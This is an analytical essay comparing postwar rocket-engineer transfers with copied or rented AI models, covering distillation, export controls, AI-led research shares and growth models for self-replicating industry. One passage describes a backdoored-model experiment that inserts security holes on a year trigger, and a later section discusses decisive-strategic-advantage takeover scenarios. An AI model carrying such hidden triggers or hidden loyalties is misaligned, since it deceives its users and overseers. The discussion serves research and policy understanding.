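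OpenAI has complained to Microsoft that Chinese firms are distilling its models, though the Chinese financial outlet Yicai does not accuse ByteDance of this (吕 (2026), in *字节跳动拟追加5亿美元微软云服务合同*). According to Yicai, Microsoft believes that ByteDance uses the models mainly for work such as writing software. ByteDance had not replied to Yicai's questions. CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* (2026) shows how uncertain ByteDance's access to the models is. A company that relies on rented AI runs the same risk Kurt Tank did when he designed the Marut around a British engine. ByteDance has some protection because it also makes its own models.

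### How far open-weight models trail

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of what models can do. On this index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other measurements give a longer delay. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can train a model on questions like the public ones, deliberately or not, so the secret tests probably better predict how it will do on new work. By this measure the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

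These delays allow a rough estimate of how much time a set of weights could save, which is rarely possible from the rocket histories. A latecomer that obtained the weights of the best closed model on sale would have an equally good model about four months sooner than if it had waited for a free one, or eight to ten months sooner by the secret tests. It would gain more from a model that the owner had not yet released.

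The estimate assumes that free models would keep arriving at the same pace. Some of them may depend on distillation from closed models. If closed companies prevented this, the free models might fall further behind and copied weights would be worth more. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could build another advantage by training directly on feedback from their users. A latecomer that copied the weights would get the results of past feedback but not the users who provide it.

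### An AI system compared with a German engineer

| | German rocket engineer | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | one employer at a time | the owner keeps the original while others run copies |
| Equipment | can give advice without any | needs chips and electricity to do anything |
| Working time | tires, falls ill, retires | can run day and night |
| Pay | could bargain, strike or leave | does not bargain, though a company selling access can |
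| Loyalty | might hold back or refuse | may refuse, or favour its maker in hidden ways |
| New knowledge | learns from colleagues if they tell him things | weights stay as they are until someone retrains the model |

When the Americans recruited von Braun, they also kept him from the Soviets, but ten countries could run copies of the same AI model. Taking one copy would leave the others in place, so denying a rival the model would mean keeping its weights secret or keeping the necessary chips from the rival.

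Agents' ability to work round the clock also matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. An agent that never stops works three eight-hour days in every 24 hours. In *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, Tunguz (2026) asks whether the gain comes more from long hours than from cleverness. The figure measures running time, not useful results, and agents can spend a long time on something a person would have abandoned.

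An AI model's refusals are easier to deal with than a person's. When Gröttrup refused an assignment, the Soviet authorities had to find someone else. Anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing, but someone who only pays for access normally has to accept the owner's rules.

Hidden loyalty is harder to deal with. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained experimental models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a developer could plant something of this kind, though it is not evidence that any company has done so in a product. The evidence for open bias is better. A US government evaluation in September 2025 found that DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many misleading Chinese government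 narratives as the American models it tested. The evaluators worked for a rival government, but anyone can download the models and check.

A copied model goes out of date, as the isolated specialists on Gorodomlya did. It has no information about methods developed after its training unless somebody supplies the documents or trains it further. Its new holder decides how much information to give it, and has less reason than the Soviets did to fear sharing new work. The German specialists could talk to British intelligence once they returned home, but a model running on the holder's own computers can't leave.

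### How much AI research AI now does

A latecomer gains more by copying a model that contains more of its researchers' expertise. Anthropic and OpenAI both published estimates of AI's share of their work in 2026.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* appeared in September. The company sorted about 15,000 tasks from its July work records into 378 detailed categories, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains. Claude then studied how people and AI divided each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's part. By this method, Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude led a task when it did most of the work from a general instruction while people supervised, and it did none entirely without people.

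The increase is striking, but Claude was rating itself. A share of tasks also differs from a share of expertise, because a few decisions about what to try can determine whether the other tasks are worth doing.

OpenAI found that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed the tasks they gave the agents, so the increase may not come only from better models.

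Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25 percent when they wrote the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI's September report found that high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and that people still chose the research priorities.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of labour in about 400,000 Claude coding sessions. Users made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. This is partly because people prefer to work that way, so it does not prove that Claude would plan badly. In another Anthropic experiment, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April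 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The models already have much of the skill needed to carry out a well-described task, and they are gaining some of the skill needed to choose one. A copy of such a model can also help build the next model, whereas a captured V-2 could help engineers design a better missile only as something to study.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, thinks most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research.

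### What a researcher is worth to a rival now

In its November survey, OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount, or alternatively 30 percent of its computing capacity. If a team's output were proportional to its size, a team of 60 with agents would produce as much as a team of 100 without them, so the agents would make each person about 1.7 times as productive (100/60). The question was hypothetical, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

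Experienced researchers are now more valuable in some respects, because someone who knows which experiments to run can direct several agents, and a good decision leads to more work than before. Anthropic's study of coding sessions supports this, since Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. A recruit who also knows what the old laboratory tried and abandoned could save the new one many expensive experiments.

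AI agents make people whose main skill is carrying out routine tasks less valuable to recruit. A latecomer can buy an agent that watches training runs for faults fairly well, so it does not need to outbid OpenAI for an engineer for that work.

The new employer also has to supply the agents. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, which comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day. A rival that hires one of them without providing similar tools gets a researcher who is less productive than they were at OpenAI. At the median rate, the $1 billion a year that ByteDance was spending would cover AI use for about 1,700 researchers, if it all went to research.

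Poaching does less damage to the old employer than it used to. When an engineer left Peenemünde, his knowledge left with him, except what he had written down or taught to others. Much of what an AI researcher contributes stays behind in the model, the code and the records of experiments, and the remaining staff can question an AI agent that has read them all. The recruit's knowledge also goes out of date faster when the field moves faster, so someone who knew the best methods in January may be of little help with the methods used in December.

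### Attempts to stop the transfers

The laboratories protect their weights more easily than their employees' knowledge. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced more than 100 security measures with its Claude Opus 4 model, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because weights are large files, such a limit gives the company time to notice a theft. Laboratories can't similarly limit what researchers remember when they leave, and California, where most of the American laboratories are, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Google DeepMind has used such agreements in Britain, in some cases for as long as a year.

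Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn. In the published assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic evidently thinks that facts about its methods would help even a rival that can buy access to Claude. A company might have other reasons to keep such evidence private, but METR saw the evidence and confirmed that its conclusions depended on it.

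On 13 January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that would have required licences worldwide for exports of advanced AI chips, with terms that varied by country (Caixin Global, 2025). The rule also covered the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, before companies had to comply with most of it.

The United States kept its controls on chips for China. According to The Business Standard's *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?*, the Commerce Department later issued guidance aimed at Chinese companies that obtained advanced chips through overseas subsidiaries, but data centres already operating could continue. In November 2026 banks paused a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips that ByteDance was going to use, while ByteDance was negotiating to rent more of OpenAI's models. A Chinese company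 may therefore find it easier to use American AI than to buy the hardware for its own AI.

American policy on admitting foreign experts has been less consistent. In September 2025 the government introduced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers need to work in the United States. Under Paperclip, the government had instead made exceptions to its immigration rules to admit German engineers.

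On 16 October 2026 China proposed restrictions of its own. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to a list of banned or restricted exports. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that China would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure. China could also restrict exports of models with certain world-leading abilities or with at least 2 trillion weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are above that size.

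Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed meetings held since June on Chinese AI export controls, involving Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI company Zhipu. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that officials call the October draft routine and say it is not aimed at any country. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Chinese analysts who explain the draft by saying that China, which used to depend on imported technology, now exports it as well and so has core technologies to protect.

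The draft has two large gaps. It covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Distillation needs only a model's answers, so foreigners could still train their models on the answers of any Chinese model they could use online. The draft also exempts technology that is already public, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Companies have had to register certain transfers in advance since the day the draft appeared (EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026)).

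### Whether copies can replace recruits

The case for copying has quickly grown stronger. Free models are only months behind the best ones, and a latecomer can download one without persuading anyone to relocate. In six months, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude led rose from almost none to about a quarter. If that continues, a copied model will soon supply most of the skills that companies used to recruit for.

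Those who think that teams still decide whether a latecomer catches up can point to the 25 percent success rate on code for running models. A latecomer with copied weights would need to write this kind of code well to get the most out of scarce chips. They can also point to Anthropic's redactions and Meta's offers, though the offers are weaker evidence about 2026 because Meta made them in 2025, before agents were doing much of the research.

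Computing capacity is the harder limit. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress. OpenAI lists computing capacity among the limits that more labour does not remove, and expects it to become more important as other limits disappear. In the survey, researchers valued their agents as much as 30 percent of their computing capacity or 40 percent of their colleagues, so a percent of computing capacity was worth more to them than a percent of staff.

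OpenAI's security restrictions in August cut the computing capacity used for one kind of training on Astra models by 59 percent in a week. Researchers had many other experiments waiting for chips, and they used about 85 percent of the freed capacity for other models.

A latecomer with plenty of chips and good engineers can probably already replace most ordinary recruitment with copied or rented models, and a few experienced researchers would add a lot by choosing what to work on. Neither models nor recruits would help much if it had few chips. It could rent a model by the hour to write software, but it would still need the hardware to train a competitive model of its own. If models keep improving at choosing research steps as they did between November 2025 and April 2026, they may reduce the need for experienced researchers within a year or two. Better models would also make each additional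 chip more useful, so a shortage of chips would be a greater disadvantage.

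## Whether acquired expertise would let a latecomer catch up in a replicator industry

The Soviet R-1 entered service in 1950, six years after Germany first fired the V-2 in combat. The delay did the Soviet Union little lasting harm, because a missile developed later could fly just as far, and by 1957 the country was ahead of the United States in intercontinental missiles. A similar delay would do much more harm in a replicator industry, whose machines can build most or all of the machines needed to enlarge it. The country that started first would spend those six years multiplying its factories.

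No replicator industry exists yet. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (Metzger, 2016) describes what may be the nearest thing, a factory near Mount Fuji where robots build about 50 other robots a day and can run unsupervised for a month at a time. But those robots don't mine ore, refine metal or make their own chips. The world economy makes all its own machines, but it needs billions of people to do so.

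### A lunar factory that copies itself

In the summer of 1980, a NASA-sponsored group at the University of Santa Clara in California designed a lunar factory that would build more of itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents the design, which begins with a 100-ton seed. Some robots would melt lunar soil into slabs for a floor, and others would dig up soil and carry it to a chemical plant. The plant would extract metals and other materials, a workshop would cast parts from them, and assembly robots would turn the parts into new machines around the factory's edge. A roof of solar cells would supply power.

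The group assumed that the seed would take a year to unpack and then produce its own mass in new machinery every year. If each 100-ton unit built one more unit a year, there would be 512 after ten years, able to make about 51,000 tons a year. Freitas and Zachary (1981) give a more famous figure of about a million tons a year, because they assume that all the existing units work together on each new one, so that it starts contributing sooner. The number of units then doubles about every eight months instead of every year.

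The hard part is what engineers call closure, meaning that the factory can make everything it consists of. Freitas and Zachary distinguish closure of matter, energy and information. They also give a test for parts. Each part needs machines to make it, and those machines may contain new kinds of parts, which need machines in turn. If every part adds an average of *n* new ones to the list, the total is:

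total parts = original parts / (1 − *n*), if *n* is less than 1

At *n* = 0.5 the list doubles, and at 0.9 it grows tenfold. At 1 or more the list never ends, so the factory can't copy itself.

The group did not show that its factory would pass this test. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, estimates that the seed would contain about a million parts, leaving the casting robot about 30 seconds for each. Listing them all would have taken tens of thousands of hours of work, so the group argued only that the factory could make the common types, such as bolts, shafts and pipes.

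Metzger puts the closure of the 1980 design at 80 percent, with Earth supplying the other 20 percent of each new factory's mass. The mass needed from Earth would grow quickly, from 20 tons for the first copy to more than 10,000 tons for the tenth doubling, which would add 512 factories.

### Starting with cruder machines

Philip Metzger, then a physicist at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, and his colleagues proposed a way to avoid landing a complete factory on the Moon. Their plan, described in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016), starts with about 8 tonnes of excavators, small chemical plants, 3D printers and robots, which operators on Earth would control by radio. These machines could not copy themselves, but they would build a second set from poor lunar alloys. That set would be two and a half times as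 heavy for the same work, and each later set would be more capable than the last.

Electronics would come from Earth at first. Lunar factories would make circuit boards by the third generation but chips only by the fifth, because chip-making equipment is heavy and complicated. In the slower version of the plan, 12 tonnes landed over about 20 years would grow into 156 tonnes of machinery with 60 humanoid robots. In the faster version, 41 tonnes would grow into 40,000 tonnes with as many as 100,000 robots.

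These figures come from a spreadsheet and are sensitive to its assumptions. Reducing the share of time the solar cells are in sunlight from 70 to 40 percent cuts the growth more than tenfold. The faster version also needs 3D printers several times as fast as the commercial ones of the time. With those commercial printers, each generation might have taken up to ten years to build the next.

Metzger and colleagues expect lunar industry to repeat centuries of development in decades because experts on Earth already know how. Their plan therefore depends on transferring that expertise, over a period closer to Bringer's whole career in France than to the three years the Soviet specialists spent in a Chinese steel plant.

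### How fast robots might multiply on Earth

On Earth, a replicator industry could start from existing mines, power stations and factories. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought estimated in 2025 that self-building robots might initially take about a year to double in number. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson uses the same figure for the period just after AGI, meaning AI that can do the mental work people do. He thinks the doubling time could eventually fall to weeks.

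Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure from government statistics. For Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, he used tables of what each of 402 American industries buys from the others, and assumed that robots and computers replace all the workers. With only one kind of machine, the calculation would be:

growth rate = new machines built per existing machine each year − share of machines that wear out each year

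doubling time = 0.693 / growth rate

Binder's full calculation, in the series *The AI industrial explosion*, gives a growth rate of 0.788 a year, or a doubling time of ten and a half months, if factories run at emergency levels and all output goes into growth. If people consumed half the output, the doubling time would be about 20 months. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expects and factories ran as they do now, it would be just over two years.

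These speeds apply to an economy already reorganised around building machines. Binder points out that the necessary robots and automated factories don't exist, and that machine tools to make them would be in short supply. He expects total production to take several years to double at first, and electricity generation about four. A commenter on his series suggested that chip production might be the bottleneck. Binder doubted this because chips are a small part of the equipment needed, but he had not studied the question in detail.

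It is also uncertain whether anyone will build such an economy. A reader who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right. A doubling time of one to two years is a reasonable assumption for estimating the effect of a delay, but it is not a forecast.

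### What each year of delay costs

Suppose two countries start with seeds of the same size, S, and both double every D years, but the latecomer starts L years after the leader. At time t, measured from the leader's start:

leader's capacity = S × 2^(t/D)

latecomer's capacity = S × 2^((t − L)/D)

latecomer's share of the total = 1 / (1 + 2^(L/D))

The last line does not contain t, so the latecomer's share stays the same however long both countries keep growing.

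| Doubling time | Share if 4 years late | Share if 3 years late | Share if 1 year late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.002% | 0.02% | 6% |
| 1 year | 6% | 11% | 33% |
| 2 years | 20% | 26% | 41% |
| 30 years | 48% | 48% | 49% |

The last row shows roughly how fast national economies have doubled in recent history, according to Forethought. At that speed, a four-year delay makes little difference to a latecomer.

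The Soviet Union put the R-1 into service about four years after the Germans arrived in autumn 1946. If a latecomer took that long to turn acquired experts into a working seed, while the leader's seed doubled every year, the latecomer would end up with about 6 percent of the combined industry. If it took one year, it would end up with 33 percent.

Each year saved therefore helps a latecomer more when growth is fast. It multiplies the latecomer's capacity by 2^(1/D), where D is the doubling time in years. This factor is 2 for a doubling time of one year but only about 1.02 for a doubling time of 30 years. The German engineers and workers probably saved the Soviet Union one to three years on the R-1. In an industry that doubled every year, the same saving would have made Soviet capacity two to eight times as large as it would otherwise have been.

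But the same growth makes a slow transfer nearly useless for closing the gap. Suppose a latecomer would start six years late on its own and four years late with foreign experts. If capacity doubles every year, the experts quadruple the latecomer's capacity, but the leader is still 16 times as large. If capacity doubles every three months, the two years saved multiply the latecomer's capacity by 256 but still leave it with a negligible share.

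Whether a latecomer could catch up depends on whether the goal is wealth or military parity. If both countries started with seeds of equal size and doubled them yearly, a latecomer that started four years late would have 64 times its original seed by the leader's tenth year, while the leader would have 1,024 times its own. That growth could make the latecomer's people much richer, but it would not bring the country's military production anywhere near the leader's.

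### Larger seeds, faster doubling and limits to growth

A latecomer can make up for a late start with a larger seed. If its seed is *k* times the size of the leader's, its share becomes:

share = *k* / (*k* + 2^(L/D))

If capacity doubles every year, a latecomer starting four years behind would need a seed 16 times as large to draw level. For the lunar factory, that would be 1,600 tons instead of 100. On Earth, a country might start with an advantage by converting existing factories. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance. A country with weaker AI but many more factories would be in that position.

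Better methods could also shorten the latecomer's doubling time. Suppose it starts four years late but doubles every 0.8 years, while the leader doubles every year. The latecomer would catch up 20 years after the leader started. By then each would have doubled its seed 20 times, making it about a million times as large, and one of them would probably have run short of some resource before that. An expert who can speed up doubling is valuable, but faster doubling takes a long time to make up for a late start.

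The effect of such a shortage depends on who owns the scarce resource. If each country can use only its own land, minerals and sunlight, the leader runs out of room first and slows down, and the latecomer catches up a few years later. If both draw on a common supply, the leader keeps whatever it has taken. If both industries doubled every year and the latecomer started four years behind, the latecomer would have about 6 percent of the supply when it ran out, and no way to get more.

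Space is the most important possible common supply. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the solar system would have an enormous advantage. Davidson argues that a country with 90 percent of world output could make a temporary lead permanent by taking 90 percent of the resources in space. He leaves open whether a first mover could take a larger share of space than it has of industry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists races for offworld resources among the challenges that could bring hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, and recommends starting now on a legal framework for property claims in space. Rules that reserve a share for a latecomer could be worth more to it than experts who arrive after the leader has taken the best sites.

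The doubling time may also shrink as an economy grows. Davidson models this with an equation in which Y is output, Y₀ is starting output and *k* is a constant (unrelated to the *k* for seed size):

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − *k*Y₀t)

Here the growth rate is proportional to output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. An economy that starts out twice as large as its rival will be 11 times as large by the time it has grown tenfold. The latecomer would fall further behind every year, even with equally good methods.

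Trade weakens this result, because countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy. Davidson notes that the United States has about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world combined, a country would first need more than half of world output. A latecomer may therefore do better by joining a large bloc than by acquiring experts and building everything alone.

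### What a copied AI could do in the engineers' place

Copies of a capable AI system could do much of what the German engineers did, and faster. Magnus and Hoch, who diagnosed the V-2's guidance fault in 1947, could help only one team at a time. Such copies could have simultaneously advised, in Chinese, all 91 of the Chinese steel plants that got machines without training.

Such a system would also be useful before a country had any advanced robots. Davidson describes AI systems telling workers in Germany how to use existing factories to build better machines. This is close to what the Soviet specialists did at Baotou, except that the AI systems would not need three years of teaching at each plant. Binder adds that robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for more than half a century. They lacked the ability to see and decide what to do, which a copied AI could supply.

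Acquired expertise would give the latecomer what Freitas and Zachary call closure of information, but not of matter or energy. It would still need ore, electricity and enough machine tools to start. Even engineers who understood every grade of steel in the V-2 could not have made the grades Soviet industry lacked without the right furnaces and materials. AI might find substitutes in days, but someone would still have to produce them.

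Almost every country depends on others for the supplies that are hardest to produce. The many essential steps in making advanced chips are spread across the world, and Davidson gives the example of the United States having to rediscover everything that ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, has learned. Landing a seed on the Moon would also require launch capacity. Metzger estimates that each ton landed near the lunar poles requires about four tons in low Earth orbit, so the 100-ton seed would require about 400. A country with excellent software but no large rocket would first have to develop one, as Korolev and von Braun did.

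The leader may also refuse to supply its best AI. Davidson asks whether American companies could instruct their AI systems not to help foreigners copy new technologies. A latecomer that only rented access would then have to find another seller. Competition makes a boycott difficult, since a company that turned away foreign customers would lose money to one that didn't. A government could forbid all its companies to sell to foreigners, though it would give up a great deal of income.

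No case in the histories cleanly tests expertise without machines. The closest is Gorodomlya, where the Germans designed missiles that nobody built. This was partly because the Germans were isolated, so the case probably understates how much a copied AI would achieve. Still, a latecomer that has the AI but not the machines should expect to spend several years mostly building ordinary equipment.

### How long a leader could keep its methods to itself

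The delay is fixed in the share formula, but in practice it depends on how quickly the leader's methods spread. Davidson and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo have debated how quickly that would happen.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, supposed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that in the past 300 years, a country with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could have conquered the world. At the higher speed, a lead of four months to three years might be enough. He thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that one AI project would be able to conquer the world.

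Countries in the Industrial Revolution did not keep such leads. Britain tried to stop its machinery and skills from leaving, and failed. Kokotajlo answered that a single AI project leaks less than a whole economy, and that leaks would not become 10 to 100 times faster, because the people and institutions would be much the same as today. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies in the American atomic bomb project and still took four more years to make a bomb. But those four years don't measure how quickly the secrets got out, because the Soviet Union also had to find uranium and build reactors.

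Kokotajlo later withdrew a central part of the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, the ability to take over the world). He had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

Kokotajlo compared two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars speeding up as they join a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between the cars grows, but the second stays three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas instead come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year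 lead to 30 years in the twentieth century. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing about 30 percent of the important research at the start might keep its lead.

His correction matters for the latecomer's share, which depends on the delay, L, divided by the doubling time, D. If shared research halves the delay whenever it halves the doubling time, the share doesn't change. But the correction applies to ideas, which can spread to the latecomer, and not to factories. A latecomer that received all the leader's designs four years late could then stop falling behind in knowledge, but it would still have to match four years of construction.

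Davidson argued in a 2025 essay that copying is hard to block. When OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, a published graph of how performance improved with more computing made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can train on the answers of any AI that a company sells, and can take apart any robot they can buy. Companies in the leading country would also want to manufacture abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. Davidson concluded that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thought this would most likely happen through a bloc extending today's chip export controls.

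Kokotajlo replied that ordinary leaking and spying happen at human speed. If the leader's economy were advancing 100 times faster than normal, foreign engineers would still need months to reverse-engineer a new product, which would be obsolete by the time they finished. Leaks might also become rarer, since fewer people would know the secrets. Davidson answered that AI would speed up copying as well as invention, and that copying should if anything be easier, because the copier starts with a working product and other clues.

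Kokotajlo had been imagining a leader with superhuman AI and rivals with only human engineers, while Davidson assumed that the rivals could also use very good AI, either their own or rented. They still disagreed about how quickly machines would multiply after the AI race was decided. Rivals would have time to get equally good AI if industry took many years to grow, but not if it doubled every few weeks or months.

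The best open-weight AI models trail the best closed ones by four to ten months, depending on the test, which gives a rough idea of how far behind a latecomer might be. If that were the only delay and industry doubled every year, the latecomer would have 36 to 44 percent of the two sides' combined industry. If industry doubled every month, a four-month delay would leave it with 6 percent and a ten-month delay with 0.1 percent. Davidson's position is therefore stronger if Binder's doubling times are about right, and Kokotajlo's is stronger if much faster machines soon replace the first ones.

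The R-1, the Soviet copy of the V-2, gives some support to each view. Soviet engineers took about as long to test and introduce it as the Germans had taken with the original, so copying is not always faster than inventing. But they spent much of that time on materials and factories, and the leader in a replicator industry would have to spend time on those too.

### Which conditions carry over from the rocket programmes

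Of the lessons from these programs, the need for suppliers applies best to a replicator industry. A shortage of chips would probably hold back a latecomer, as the lack of guidance instruments held back Egypt's missiles and the lack of suitable engines held back India's Marut. Dependence on foreign suppliers would also become more dangerous as the industry grew, because a factory that has to import a fixed share of its parts needs twice as many after every doubling. An embargo that would stop only a small shipment in the first year could stop the growth of a whole economy ten years later.

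Skilled local workers would matter at first. Forethought expects AI-directed human labour to come before robots that can replicate without people, so a latecomer would need technicians who can carry out unfamiliar instructions. AI would remove the language barrier that limited the gains in parts of Karelia. It would also remove much of the need for local designers. Once robots did the physical work, a country with few engineers might do nearly as well as one with many.

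Until the seed worked, a replicator industry would need steady funding just as rocket programs did. Metzger thinks a self-sufficient space industry would take two to four decades to establish, which is longer than most governments fund a single program. Once the seed started to double, its own output could supply further growth, though a government could still slow that growth by using the output for something else.

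The rocket case is a poor guide to how much time a latecomer has. France lost little by letting its engineers at Vernon spend the 1950s on a small research rocket, since other countries' rockets did not make French ones less useful. In an industry that doubled yearly, a rival would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. The rival could then outbid the latecomer for materials, or produce enough weapons to threaten it. Binder calculates that even a two-year head start would give the leader four times the latecomer's production.

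A leader would find it harder to keep expertise from a latecomer when that expertise is in an AI model rather than a person. American officials kept the rocket engineer Qian Xuesen from leaving the country for five years, but a leader could not recover a copy of its model that had already got out. It could still withhold chips from the latecomer.

The largest difference is that a country could use a captured replicator to make more. A V-2 could not build another V-2, so a rival that had one still needed drawings, engineers and a working organisation. A complete seed would contain its own designs, the AI to carry them out and the machines to make copies, so a country that bought or stole one would not need to recruit anybody.

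A latecomer would gain less from acquiring a seed without full closure. Freitas and Zachary use the term "vitamin parts" for the few percent of a factory, such as microelectronics and ball bearings, that it might have to get from outside. A leader could export robots that made everything except their own chips, and sell the chips separately. A latecomer with such robots could expand only as fast as the leader supplied chips, unless it had its own chip plants and people or AI systems that knew how to make the chips.
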